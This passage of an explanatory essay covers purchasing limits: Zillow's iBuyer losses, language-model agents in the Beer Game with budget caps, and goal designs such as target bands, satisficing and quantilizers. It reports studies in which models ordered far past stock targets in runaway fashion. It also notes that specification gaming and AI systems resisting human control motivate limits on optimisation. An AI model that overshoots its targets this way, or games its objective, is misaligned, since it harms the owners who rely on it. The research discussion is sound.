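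Buying more houses does not solve the problem. If owners accepted offers at random, the high and low errors would mostly cancel out. The total error on 10,000 houses would have a standard deviation of $15,000 × √10,000, or $1.5 million, which is 0.05% of $3 billion in purchases. But owners reject all the low offers, so there are no low errors to offset the high ones.

The obvious remedy is to offer less than the estimate. If the buyer subtracts a margin m, owners accept only when the error is at least m, and the formula becomes:

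average overpayment = σ × φ(m/σ) ÷ (1 − Φ(m/σ)) − m

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of that point.

| Margin below the estimate | Share of offers accepted | Average overpayment | Total on 10,000 houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $12,000 | $120 million |
| $7,500 | 31% | $9,600 | $96 million |
| $15,000 | 16% | $7,900 | $79 million |
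| $30,000 | 2% | $5,600 | $56 million |

The margin reduces the overpayment but never removes it, because no owner in this example will sell for less than the house is worth. It also means far fewer owners accept, so with a $30,000 margin the buyer would need to make about 440,000 offers to get its 10,000 houses.

An iBuyer can make money only because real owners will take less for a quick and certain sale. Suppose they will accept up to $15,000 below the true value and the buyer offers $15,000 below its estimate. Half of the owners accept, as before. The estimates for those houses are still $12,000 too high on average, but the buyer pays $15,000 less than it estimated, so it gains about $3,000 a house, or 1% of the price, before renovation and selling costs.

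The example also assumes that owners know exactly what their houses are worth. Real owners don't, and some will accept a low offer by mistake, which weakens the effect. But owners also know about problems a model may miss, such as damp or noisy neighbours, which strengthens it. According to the third-quarter shareholder letter, quoted in Swanson's *Zillow Offers Shuts Down*, only about 10% of serious sellers who asked for an offer accepted one. Selection could therefore have been substantial, although many of the other 90% may have declined for reasons unrelated to Zillow's estimate.

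### A bad model, a turning market or an override

The winner's curse would have affected Zillow in every quarter, including the profitable second quarter of 2021, so it can't explain the swing by itself.

House prices kept rising, but monthly growth slowed from 2.3% in the spring to 0.9% by November, according to Fortune's *Home price growth decelerates again forecast models say peak rate behind us* (2022). Four months at the faster rate add about 9.5% to a house's price, while four months at the slower rate add about 3.6%. The difference of about 6 percentage points is roughly three times the 2% error that Zillow had allowed itself. The slowdown also affected other iBuyers. Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report* shows that the industry's median markup between buying and reselling a house fell from 6.7% to 1.8% in one quarter.

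A slowing market doesn't explain why Zillow did so much worse than its competitors. RealTrends' *iBuyer market share surged in Q3 2021* found that two other iBuyers, Opendoor and Offerpad, improved their net result per house in 2021, while Zillow's got worse even excluding its write-down. The comparison is rough because it divides each company's total profit or loss by the number of houses sold, which includes overheads as well as pricing.

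When an analyst asked how much of the problem came from optimistic forecasts and how much from the market, Zillow blamed its forecasts. Allen Parker, the chief financial officer, said Zillow had decided to buy faster after a good first quarter, when its forecasting process was not keeping up with rising prices. The forecasts were too low at first, but after price growth slowed, Zillow agreed to prices that were too high.

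The investors alleged that managers had caused the second error. According to their complaint, Zillow had missed its buying targets by June 2021 because its algorithms underestimated how fast prices were rising. Under a programme called Project Ketchup, managers then raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%, and purchases more than doubled in one quarter. Zillow publicly credited better pricing models and strong demand. Its lawyers denied fraud. Zillow's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the Supreme Court to hear the case, describes the changes as manual adjustments to make the algorithms more accurate.

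These explanations are compatible, as a variation on the worked example shows. The margin is still $15,000 and owners will still accept $15,000 less, but the model starts out 7%, or $21,000, too low. Managers correct this by adding $21,000 to every offer. Then price growth slows and the model is no longer too low, but the extra $21,000 stays in the offers.

| Situation | Share of offers accepted | Average result per house, before costs |
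|---|---|---|
| Model 7% too low | 8% | $8,200 gain |
| Managers add 7% to correct it | 50% | $3,000 gain |
| Model no longer too low, but the 7% stays | 92% | $8,400 loss |

When a model's estimates are too low, the company makes good profits on too few houses, much like Zillow in the spring. When the correction for those estimates is outdated, the company rapidly buys houses at a loss. On this reading, the managers were not wrong to override the model at first, since it was too cautious. Their mistake was to buy heavily using a correction that suited only a fast-rising market, much as Citigroup kept its pandemic price threshold for two years. I don't think we can be that certain about Zillow, because the public record does not establish how long the increases lasted or how many offers they affected.

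The size of the loss also suggests that the estimates for many houses shared an error. According to the complaint, Zillow overpaid for nearly 18,000 houses and wrote down up to $569 million, or about $32,000 a house. Part of that is the cost of selling, but it is still far more than the $12,000 that selection produces in the example. Selection alone could explain the loss only if Zillow's estimates were much less accurate than the example assumes.

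No court has decided which account is right. The district court let most of the claims proceed and in 2024 allowed investors who had bought Zillow shares between August and November 2021 to sue as a group. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the 2024 decision in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal in October 2026, according to KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*. Three weeks later Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million, subject to a judge's approval, according to Bishop's *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit* (2026). Zillow admitted no wrongdoing and expected insurance to cover about $48 million, according to Stempel's *Zillow va verser 212,5 millions de dollars pour régler un recours collectif*, a French version of the Reuters report. If the judge approves the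 settlement, the claims about Project Ketchup will not go to trial.

### Limits on the whole portfolio

A per-order limit would not have caught this fault. A cap of $350,000 on each $300,000 house would allow almost every offer in the worked example, including nearly all the bad ones. A rule against paying more than the model's estimate would be no better, because the estimate itself is wrong. A second valuation would reveal little about a single house, since two equally accurate valuations often differ by $20,000 by chance.

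A cumulative limit on the rate of purchases gives a company time to see resale prices before it buys many more houses. In the third quarter Zillow bought more than three houses for each one it sold, so it had no resale price for most of what it was buying. A cap of one and a half times sales would have limited purchases that quarter to 4,548 houses instead of 9,680. Such a cap slows growth, which is a drawback for a business that expects to profit only at a large scale.

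A cap on total inventory limits the loss when the forecast is wrong. On $3.76 billion of houses, each 1% error in the resale price costs about $38 million. Under a $1 billion cap, about twice what Zillow held at the end of 2020, the same error would cost at most $10 million. The cap has to include houses under contract, just as the order-up-to rule has to count stock on order. When Zillow announced the closure, it still expected its inventory to grow for the rest of the year because it had already agreed to buy more houses.

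Zillow could measure forecast drift against its 2% target, but it did not treat the target as a hard limit. The second quarter's profit of 5.76% was nearly three times the upper bound, and this unexpectedly large profit was evidence that the forecasts were unreliable. A rule to pause expansion whenever results were above or below the target range would have applied that summer, before Zillow made most of its third-quarter purchases.

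Resale results arrive late, so a buyer also needs faster signals. One is the share of owners who accept, which jumps from 50% to 92% in the example when the correction stays in place after it is no longer needed. Another is an independent valuation of recent purchases. Across 100 houses, random differences average out to less than $2,000, so an average overpayment of $12,000 stands out. The second valuation must not share the first one's assumptions about future prices, or both will become wrong in the same way. Acceptance can also rise for harmless reasons, such as a competitor leaving town, so a sudden jump is a better reason to pause new offers and investigate than to close the business.

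## AI agents in the Beer Game: what a fixed budget changes

Zillow bought its houses from thousands of unconnected owners, but most shops buy from a wholesaler, which places its own orders further up the supply chain. Each supplier uses the orders it receives to decide how much to order, so one buyer's mistake can affect the next buyer's order. The standard way to study this is the Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Researchers have recently put language models in all four roles and tested whether a fixed budget keeps their orders under control.

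Every week, each player decides how many cases of beer to order from the next firm up the chain, except the factory, which decides how many to produce. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players can't talk to each other. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which an order takes a week to reach the supplier and the goods take two more weeks to arrive. A player pays $0.50 a week for each case in stock and $1 a week for each case in its backlog (cases it owes but cannot yet deliver). Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week from then on.

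That change alone is enough to cause overordering. When players run short, they order more, see nothing arrive for weeks, and order more again. By the time the beer arrives, they have bought far too much, like the shop that placed each night's order without counting the earlier ones.

### Why orders swing more than sales

Orders tend to vary more at each step away from the customer, a pattern researchers call the bullwhip effect. Even without panic or mistakes, a sensible order-up-to rule will produce it if the firm keeps updating its forecast.

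Suppose a firm sets its target stock at L weeks of average sales and calculates the average from the last p weeks. Each week it replaces what it sold and adds any change in the target. The average changes because the newest week enters it and the oldest drops out, so:

order = newest week's sales + (L ÷ p) × (newest week's sales − sales in the week that dropped out)

The newest week therefore counts 1 + L/p times, and the week that dropped out counts −L/p times. If sales in different weeks are independent, the variances add up like this:

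variance of orders ÷ variance of sales = (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

Chen, Drezner, Ryan and Simchi-Levi published this result in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (2000). It is a lower bound because orders vary even more if the firm also recalculates its safety stock from recent sales. With L = 2 and p = 4, orders have at least 2.5 times the variance of sales. With p = 20, this minimum falls to 1.22 times, but the longer average takes 20 weeks to catch up fully with a real change in demand.

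The effect compounds if each firm forecasts from the orders it receives. If four firms in a row each multiply the variance by 2.5, it grows about 39-fold, compared with slightly more than doubling if each multiplies it by 1.22. The table applies the four-week rule to the Beer Game's rise in demand and leaves out the delays between firms.

| Cases per week | Before the rise | First four weeks after it | Next four weeks |
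|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Retailer orders | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Wholesaler orders | 4 | 13 | 7 |
| Distributor orders | 4 | 17.5 | 4 |
| Factory produces | 4 | 24.3 | 0 |

Every firm follows the same reasonable rule and counts its stock correctly. When customers want four more cases a week, the factory makes 20 more and then stops completely, because the rule produces a negative order.

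### Language models in all four roles

Long and colleagues gave each role to a separate copy of a language model. Every week the model received a description of its stock, its backlog, the latest order from the customer it supplied, and its last order and delivery. It then output the number of cases to order. The researchers prompted it to minimise its costs. They ran each set-up repeatedly and compared the costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played the same game in teams.

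Over 20 weeks, the student teams' average cost was $3,207. Without any help, GPT-5 mini averaged $2,142 and Llama 4 Maverick averaged $2,080, while the older GPT-4o mini averaged $7,093. The small model Qwen-3 4B had a cost of $728. With live customer demand and a budget as well, its cost fell to $652, about 80% below the students' average.

A few very bad teams raise that average considerably. The median student team spent $1,735, and seven of the 11 teams in the comparison did better than GPT-5 mini's unaided average. Only one team beat Qwen. People can also place runaway orders in this game. The researchers excluded a twelfth team, which had run up a cost of $208,920, as an anomaly.

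The models' average costs also hide bad runs. In 30 runs of a longer, 25-week game, GPT-5 mini averaged $3,927, but its worst run cost $8,644. Llama 4 Maverick averaged $4,026 with a worst run of $8,912, and Qwen-3 4B averaged $1,585 with a worst run of $2,847. Customers bought the same amounts in every run. A firm that uses one of these agents gets only one run, which may cost as much as the worst run in the test.

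### The agent bullwhip

Long and colleagues call the growth of these differences between runs the "agent bullwhip". The ordinary bullwhip effect is measured by comparing orders with sales within one game. For the agent bullwhip, they compare the same firm's order in the same week across many games with identical demand. The effect is present when the variation in these orders grows from one firm to the next up the chain, or from one week to the next within a firm.

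With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders barely differed between runs by week 15, but the wholesaler's differed noticeably, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. Each firm's orders also became less consistent as the game went on. A slightly different order in week six leaves a different stock level in week nine, which changes the model's input and leads to another different order.

To check whether the rise in demand was responsible, the researchers held customer demand at four cases throughout. Order sizes still became more variable up the chain and over time.

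A simplified mathematical model in the same paper shows why small inconsistencies matter. Suppose each agent makes a random error with variance σ² when it sets its target stock, and each firm multiplies the variance of the orders it receives by at least Γ. The random errors alone then give the factory's orders a variance of at least:

2σ² × (1 + Γ + Γ² + Γ³)

The factor of 2 arises because each error affects two orders. A target that is five cases too high adds five cases to this week's order and takes five off next week's, when the agent returns to the right target. Even if forecasts are so steady that Γ is close to 1, the factory's orders have about eight times the variance of a single agent's error. If Γ is 2.5, they have about 51 times the variance.

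### A hard limit on total spending

The researchers then gave each agent a fixed budget and did not let its orders exceed the money left. This limit lowered the average cost in the 20-week game for every model they tried it on.

| Model | Average cost without a budget | Average cost with a budget | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | $1,608 | −25% |
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | $4,351 | −39% |
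| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 | $1,235 | −41% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $728 | $708 | −3% |

The budget works by stopping an agent that has run out of stock from placing a huge order. That also protects the firms above, because they never receive the huge order and so never scale it up. Qwen had little to gain in the shorter game because it seldom ordered wildly. (The appendix labels the Qwen model in these runs as Qwen2.5 3B, while the main text calls it Qwen-3 4B.)

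The budget also made Llama 4 Maverick more consistent. Long and colleagues report that the standard deviation between runs fell from 46% to 37% of the mean. Their table for the 25-week game gives 52% without a budget, but 46% is the right baseline because it has a matching figure with the budget, and both appear to come from the 20-week game. The percentages understate the improvement because the mean fell too. In dollars, the standard deviation dropped by more than half, from about $960 to about $460.

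In the 25-week game, the researchers tested Qwen-3 4B with a budget cap of twice total customer demand. Average cost fell by 22%, variation fell from 26% to 12%, and the worst of 30 runs cost 45% less. Errors have more time to build up in the longer game, which may be why the cap helped much more than the 3% in the first table.

A real buyer could not set the cap at twice total demand, because they would not know future demand. Customers in the 25-week game buy 184 cases, so the cap is 368. A shop that expected sales to stay at four cases a week would forecast 100 cases and set its cap at 200. That would leave 16 cases to spare, or two weeks' sales at the new rate of eight a week, and the shop might well run short near the end. Long and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which the lemonade shop's caps also had in the heatwave. They do not report how the savings change as the cap gets looser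 or tighter, which someone setting a real budget would most want to know.

Blocking orders may explain only part of the budget's effect. The prompt has a slot for budget information, so agents may also have ordered less because they knew about the limit. With a total budget, an agent could still spend most of the money in one bad week and have little left for the rest of the game, so a per-order limit would also be useful.

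### Asking the model again

A common way to make a language model more consistent is to ask it the same question several times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 answers for each order and then with 100. Neither reduced the variation between runs, and taking the median answer gave similar results.

Voting removes random slips, but it can't correct an error that most of the answers share. Suppose the right order is 8 cases and the model proposes 20 in 60% of its answers. A vote among 100 answers will result in an order of 20 almost every time. If the split is 52% to 48%, the result will be 20 in about two runs out of three and 8 in the rest. The runs will then diverge because they have different stock levels, and later votes will be about different situations.

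The researchers concluded that the models had no stable method for ordering and overreacted to backlogs or neglected goods already on the way. Owners who want a second opinion on an AI agent's order should therefore not ask the same model with the same information.

Rewording the instructions was also unreliable. Replacing "minimize total costs" with an instruction to minimise the weighted average of backlog and holding costs reduced GPT-4o mini's cost by 44%. The main text describes the effect on more advanced models as negligible, but the appendix shows that the new wording raised GPT-5 mini's average cost by 22% and Qwen's by 70%. Some of that increase may be chance, given how much the runs vary, but an owner still cannot safely assume that a clearer-sounding goal will lead to better orders.

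### Training the model to order

Further training lowered costs more than the budget did. The researchers trained one Qwen-3 4B model to play all four roles in many simulated games with random demand. They compared the costs that followed each order with the costs at the same point in other games, then adjusted the model to make orders that led to lower costs more likely. Separate copies of the trained model then played the standard game, each seeing only its own firm's information.

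| Qwen-3 4B, 25-week game | Average cost | Variation between runs | Worst of 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| Budget only | about $1,240 | 12% | about $1,570 |
| Training only | $952 | 13% | $1,353 |

The budget produced most of the improvement in the worst run and all of the improvement in consistency, but only a little over half of the saving in average cost. This is roughly what one would expect from a limit, which blocks the most expensive orders but doesn't teach the agent to choose better ones. Adding the budget to the trained model brought only small further gains.

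Most firms cannot retrain a commercial model such as GPT-5 mini, and the successful training method needed data from all four firms. Training a separate model for each firm on that firm's costs alone made the supply chain perform worse than no training did. The successful method also judged each agent by its own firm's costs, so it seems to have worked because it pooled the four firms' experience in one model.

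Training does not set a limit either. The trained agents never ordered 100 cases or more in the test, but nothing would have blocked an order for 1,000. The test used steady demand of four and then eight cases, and a trained model might behave differently if its data contained a wrong unit. A budget would still apply then, unless the error also affected the budget.

### Are the agents steadier than people?

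Other experiments confirm that language models produce the bullwhip effect, but its size varies between studies. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, and found the effect in all of them. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the worst of the five, the standard deviation of orders grew by factors of 19 and 29 between neighbouring firms. A factor of 19 in standard deviation is a factor of more than 360 in variance, compared with 2.5 for the four-week forecasting rule. These ratios can look extreme when the lower firm's orders hardly vary, so they don't translate directly into costs.

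The same model had done best at a simpler task, choosing one order for one sales period. That kind of test would have poorly predicted its behavior in a supply chain with delays.

In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. They ran 32 games of 20 weeks with DeepSeek and GPT models, including GPT-5, and drew customer demand at random from zero to eight cases. Orders still became more variable further up the chain, but their average variance was between 29 and 58, compared with 1,148 and 8,434 in two studies of human players.

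The gap in median variance is smaller, with medians between 12 and 23 for the models and of 20 and 31 for the humans. Typical human players were therefore only somewhat more erratic than the models, and a few extreme human results account for nearly all of the gap in the averages. Long and colleagues' students showed the same pattern. These models may be safer than people mainly because they produce fewer disasters, which is also the main benefit of a hard limit.

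Jiang and colleagues also looked for the cause of the swings. If a player counts stock correctly, a case on order should reduce the next order by as much as a case on the shelf. In every set-up, the agents gave less weight to cases on order than to cases on the shelf, as human players do. They partly repeated the shop's failure to count cases on order, even though they had the information to keep track.

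When the researchers gave a stronger model to just one firm (the wholesaler, the distributor or the factory), that firm's costs fell but the whole chain's costs rose. Upgrading all four firms helped, and so did showing every agent the stock and backlog of the whole chain. With both changes, the DeepSeek chain's total cost fell from 751 to 407. Zhao and colleagues also found that sharing information reduced the bullwhip effect, and one of Qwen-2.5-72B's ratios fell from 13.8 to 4.5.

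In Long and colleagues' experiment, telling every agent the current week's customer demand reduced costs for all four models. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility helped GPT-4o mini even more, but made the stronger models do worse than they did with current demand alone.

### Newer models and older rules

Long and colleagues used models that are small or date from 2025, and none of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026. The closest test is in *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), where DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 played the retailer for 25 weeks while fixed rules ran the other three firms. Weekly demand jumped from 100 to 400 units early in the game.

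The newer models were not consistently better. With simple step-by-step prompting, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total cost was 46,700, compared with 25,400 for the older DeepSeek-V3. GLM-5.2 had the lowest cost, at 21,200. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the same reported cost under five of the seven prompting methods, so most of the methods seem to have made little or no difference to its orders. Yang and colleagues did not test a budget, so it is unclear whether a spending cap would cut a current model's costs by 40%, by 3% or not at all. A better model would need the cap less often, but the cap would add little cost in weeks when the model ordered sensibly.

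Another option is to let a conventional rule calculate the order. Jiang and colleagues ran a simple rule that tracked recent demand and capped each order, and found no statistically significant bullwhip effect. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared conventional rules with AI agents on 1,320 purchasing problems with a single buyer. Each method's score was its profit as a percentage of what a buyer would earn by meeting all demand with no stock left over. An order-up-to rule with a cap on order size scored 45%, Gemini 3 Flash alone scored 49%, and Gemini given the rule's recommendation scored 54%.

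The best way to divide work between the model and the rule depended on the supplier. When deliveries were predictable, the model did best forecasting demand and leaving the rule to calculate the order. When some orders never arrived, the rule did badly because it kept counting them as stock on the way, while Gemini could work out that an order was lost and replace it. Gemini was much worse at adjusting to costs. It ended 74% of periods with stock left over when running out cost the same as holding a spare unit, and 76% when running out cost 19 times as much. Telling such an agent that spare stock is expensive may therefore have little effect on what it buys.

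*SabreAgent* (2026) uses the language model only to help design the ordering rule. Ordinary software then places the orders without calling the model. An owner can test a fixed rule like this with absurd inputs before it spends any money, and the same data always produces the same order.

Baek and colleagues also tested something close to a confirmation step. In a classroom experiment with 69 participants, people saw the AI agent's recommendation and its reasons, then chose the final order. They scored 53%, compared with 48% for the same system without a person. When participants could only give the agent general advice every four periods, the score was 46%. Reviewing each order seems to have helped, partly because people noticed lost deliveries that the agent had missed. But each participant managed one product at a time, and a manager with thousands of orders to approve could give each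 one much less attention.

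## Giving the buyer a target instead of a quantity to maximise

The budgets in the Beer Game limited what an agent could spend without changing its goal. An owner can also change the goal. A system told to "buy as much as is profitable" may never have a reason to stop, while one told to "keep about 300 cases in stock" has a reason to stop when it reaches that level. In theory, this makes the second goal much less sensitive to small errors in the numbers, but language models given a target sometimes drift a long way past it.

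### One order, several goals

The lemonade shop has 150 cases in stock or on order and needs 167 more. Suppose a case costs the shop $10 and sells for $14. A discount store will buy any surplus at $9.50 a case, so the shop loses 50 cents on each one. The supplier has 10,000 cases for sale.

Now suppose the purchasing system overestimates the discount store's price by $1. Each surplus case then appears to earn 50 cents.

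| Goal | Order if the estimate is right | Order if it is $1 too high | Actual profit with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise units or revenue | 10,000 | 10,000 | −$4,249 |
| Maximise estimated profit | 167 | 10,000 | −$4,249 |
| Maximise estimated profit, minus $2 for each case outside a stock band of 300 to 330 | 167 | 180 | $662 |
| Find the smallest order with an estimated profit of at least $600 | 150 | 150 | $600 |
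| Pick at random any order with an estimated profit of at least $600 | 150 to 303 | 150 to 10,000 | −$1,786 on average |

A system that maximises units or revenue buys everything on offer even when its estimates are perfect, because its goal leaves out cost. Adding cost to the goal helps only while the estimate is right. With the $1 error, the system predicts a profit of $5,585 on an order that loses $4,249.

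With the target band, the $2 penalty outweighs the imaginary gain of 50 cents, so the system stops at the top of the band. It buys 13 cases too many, which costs the shop $6.50. A matching penalty below the band keeps the system from ordering too little.

A flat penalty can still be too small. If the system treated the price of a case as the price of a bottle, it would value a surplus case at $252, and a $2 penalty would make no difference. A penalty that grows with the square of the overshoot is more robust. If being x cases above the band costs cx², an apparent gain of e dollars a case produces an overshoot of e ÷ 2c cases. With c at 5 cents, the 50-cent error produces an overshoot of 5 cases, and the bottle error produces one of 2,420. That is much better than 10,000, but the shop would still want a hard limit.

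The systems in the last two rows accept any order that is good enough. *New paper* (2015), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, describes this as "satisficing", or choosing an action that reaches some minimum expected value. The threshold doesn't determine which acceptable order the system picks. With the error, every order of 150 cases or more appears to be good enough. A system that tries small orders first does fine, while one that picks at random usually loses money. The owner therefore also needs to specify how the system chooses among the orders that pass the threshold.

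### How much a wrong estimate can cost

Even a maximiser can do little harm if its estimates are fairly accurate for every order it may place. Let V(a) be the true value of order a and U(a) its estimated value, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε for any allowed order. Let b be the order with the highest estimate and a* the order that is really best. Then:

V(b) ≥ U(b) − ε ≥ U(a*) − ε ≥ V(a*) − 2ε

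The first step holds because the estimate for b is at most ε too high. The second holds because b has the highest estimate, and the third because the estimate for a* is at most ε too low. Choosing the order with the highest estimate therefore loses at most 2ε compared with choosing the best one.

If every estimate is within $50 of the order's true value, choosing the order with the highest estimate can lose at most $100 compared with choosing the best one. For example, the system might value an order worth $500 at $450 and one worth $401 at $451, then choose the second and lose $99. The $100 limit accounts for the winner's curse that affected Zillow, since it covers the case where the chosen order is the most overvalued one.

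The proof needs one ε that covers every allowed order. In the shop, the error is $1 for each surplus case, so it grows from $33 for an order of 200 cases to $9,833 for an order of 10,000. The bound still holds in the second case, but it only limits the shop's loss to $19,666, which is little protection. If the supplier had unlimited stock, no finite ε would cover every order.

A cap restores the guarantee. If the shop allows orders of up to 200 cases, ε is $33 and the loss is at most $66. In fact, the system orders 200 cases and loses $16.50 compared with the best order. Besides blocking enormous orders, the cap keeps the system choosing among orders for which its estimates are reasonable.

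The comparison is only with the best *allowed* order, so the bound does not include any profit the shop loses when it needs a larger order than the cap allows, as in the heatwave.

An owner could set the cap near the largest order whose results the shop has seen, and raise it as evidence accumulates. The shop has seen what happens after orders of 150 or 200 cases, but it has no evidence about its estimates for 10,000. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) discusses a similar problem in general-purpose AI. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises for it. The paper argues that developers cannot know in advance where this breakdown begins, and that optimisation therefore needs a limit chosen on principle, because waiting for the breaking point may be too late. Much of the argument concerns AI systems that resist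 human control, which is a very different situation from ordering stock, but the shop also cannot know in advance where its estimates will fail.

### Choosing at random from trusted orders

Past orders can also serve as the options the system chooses from. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a design called a quantilizer, which starts from a distribution of actions that the owner trusts. For the shop, this might be the orders that an experienced manager has placed. The system ranks them by estimated value, keeps the best fraction q and picks one of those at random. It imitates the manager when q is 1, and as q approaches zero it picks the order with the highest estimated value among those the manager has placed.

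The random choice limits how much more often any one mistake can happen. The orders the system keeps had a combined probability of q in the trusted distribution. The system multiplies each of their probabilities by 1/q so that they add up to 1, so no order becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If the harm from an order is never negative, the expected harm is also at most 1/q times what it was under the trusted distribution.

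Suppose one of the manager's 1,000 past orders was a mistake that cost $50,000, and q is 0.1. The system keeps the 100 top-ranked orders and picks one at random. If the mistake is not among them, the system will never pick it. If a wrong unit makes the mistake look very profitable, it will be among them, and the system will pick it once in 100 times on average. A maximiser would pick it every time if it ranked first. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it.

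A rate of one in 100 orders is still ten times the manager's own. The expected harm rises from $50 an order to as much as $500, so a quantilizer makes sense only if the benefit of its better orders outweighs the added harm.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee holds. If the trusted orders have an average hidden cost of k, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected estimated value minus k/q. This assumes that the estimate misses only costs. If orders might also have unlimited hidden benefits, quantilizing has no guarantee, and the safest choice is to imitate the manager exactly. There is also no guarantee if the system may place orders the manager never would, so a quantilizer built on ordinary weeks can't place the large order needed in a heatwave.

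Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple video games where the score was a poor stand-in for what the designer wanted. In one, the score depended on how far a figure leaned forward, while the real aim was to hop forward without falling. Agents that maximised the score did badly at the real aim in all three games, and the quantilizers beat them. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 did substantially better in the hopping game, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. A shop whose manager already orders well might gain very little from a quantilizer.

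Ordering every night creates a more serious problem because the risk accumulates. Over a year, a manager who makes a ruinous mistake once in 1,000 orders has about a 31% chance of making at least one, while a quantilizer that makes one once in 100 orders has a 97% chance. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they make repeated choices.

Orders that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. Suppose the estimate favours large orders, so the tenth it ranks highest are also the largest tenth. If a manager's daily orders vary independently, all seven will be this large in about one week in 10 million. The quantilizer places seven such orders every week. Each one looks familiar, as did the nightly orders placed without counting earlier ones, but the total is far larger than any the manager would have bought.

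One remedy is to treat a whole week of orders as a single action. The system ranks the manager's past weeks, keeps the best tenth and follows one of them at random. A ruinous week is then at most ten times as likely as under the manager, however many orders it contains. But ten years of records contain only about 520 weeks, and many will not suit the current weather or stock.

LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Someone who proposed risk-averse AI told a reader of Forethought's newsletter that how to train such an AI is an open problem. Those judgements are about advanced AI, and it would be easy to write a program that ranks past orders in a spreadsheet and picks from the top. It is much harder to be sure that the spreadsheet is reliable, since past orders may include plenty of mistakes that nobody recorded as mistakes.

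Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) objects that making an agent optimise less strongly restricts its planning everywhere and significantly reduces its performance. This matters less for the shop because, in the first example, settling for 150 cases instead of 167 costs $68, while the maximiser's error costs thousands of dollars.

### Language models with a target

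A target works well in a formula because the formula always calculates the distance to it, but a language model receives the target as text and has to act on it every time. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested how well two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could do this. Each test had 10 runs of 100 steps. At each step the model saw the current levels and the reward for its last action, then replied with one or two numbers.

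| Environment | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable resource | Harvest potatoes, which regrow faster when more remain | GPT-4o mini harvested too little and Claude too much |
| One target | Keep one level near its target despite random changes | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Two targets | Keep two independent levels near their targets | Both models pushed one level far above its target in some runs |
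| Two open-ended goals | Divide up to 10 units between goals with diminishing rewards | Both models often neglected one goal |

The models succeeded in the environment with one target, which is much like restocking a single product, but most shops sell more than one. With two targets, each set at 100, GPT-4o mini kept both levels fairly close for 41 steps of one run. It then kept adding to the second level even though it was already too high, and finished 227 above the target. In another run, its additions grew from 15 to 20 to 25 and eventually to 325, and the level finished 10,978 above its target of 100.

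An order-up-to rule with the same numbers would have added nothing once the level passed 100. A cap of 10 units per step would have stopped the accelerating run, but not a third run, in which the model repeatedly added 5 units and finished 131 above the target. An owner who gives a language model a stock target should therefore also put the target in ordinary software that blocks any order that would take stock above the band.

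The fourth environment did have a cap of 10 units per step, which the models had to divide between two goals. Because the rewards diminished, the best policy was to keep the totals balanced. In one run, Claude split the units fairly evenly at first, but gave all 10 to the first goal from step 11 onwards and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. The cap limited the overall total but did not prevent this imbalance. An explicit hint about balancing improved results but did not eliminate the problem.

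Pihlakas and Kuriakose identified the failures by hand and did not publish overall failure rates. They wanted to show the patterns in individual runs, and averages can hide failures that begin at different times. Their results are therefore good evidence that such failures happen but poor evidence of how often. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta about the same experiments, reports that some runs went well to the end, but models usually did not recover once they began to fail.

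One possible cause is that a model copies the pattern of its own recent actions instead of responding to the current level. These tasks did not strictly require the transcript of earlier steps, so a shop could give its agent the current stock and target each night without a list of previous decisions. The shop would still have to include goods on order. This would remove the pattern to copy, but might not help if the cause is something else. A later version of *BioBlue* favours this explanation in its abstract but does not explain why the failures occur only when a model has several goals.

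### Newer models and the cost of surplus

The February 2026 revision of the *BioBlue* experiments still covers only the two 2024 models. Later work on other tasks suggests that other models also drift over long tasks. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) reports that agents' performance falls sharply as tasks require longer sequences of dependent actions. In *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), the same model completed a task in some runs and drifted off course in others, and the further it drifted, the less likely it was to recover. Neither study tests stock targets, so they don't show whether a current model would keep buying past one. The runaway orders in *BioBlue* may be a weakness of small, old models.

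A penalty for buying too much also has to affect how much the model orders. Researchers test this with the newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders once for a single period and loses money on anything unsold. In one test from *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025), demand was equally likely to be any value in a range, and the best order for a low-profit product was 75 units. GPT-4 ordered 175 on average and GPT-4o ordered 169, compared with 134 for human participants in an earlier experiment.

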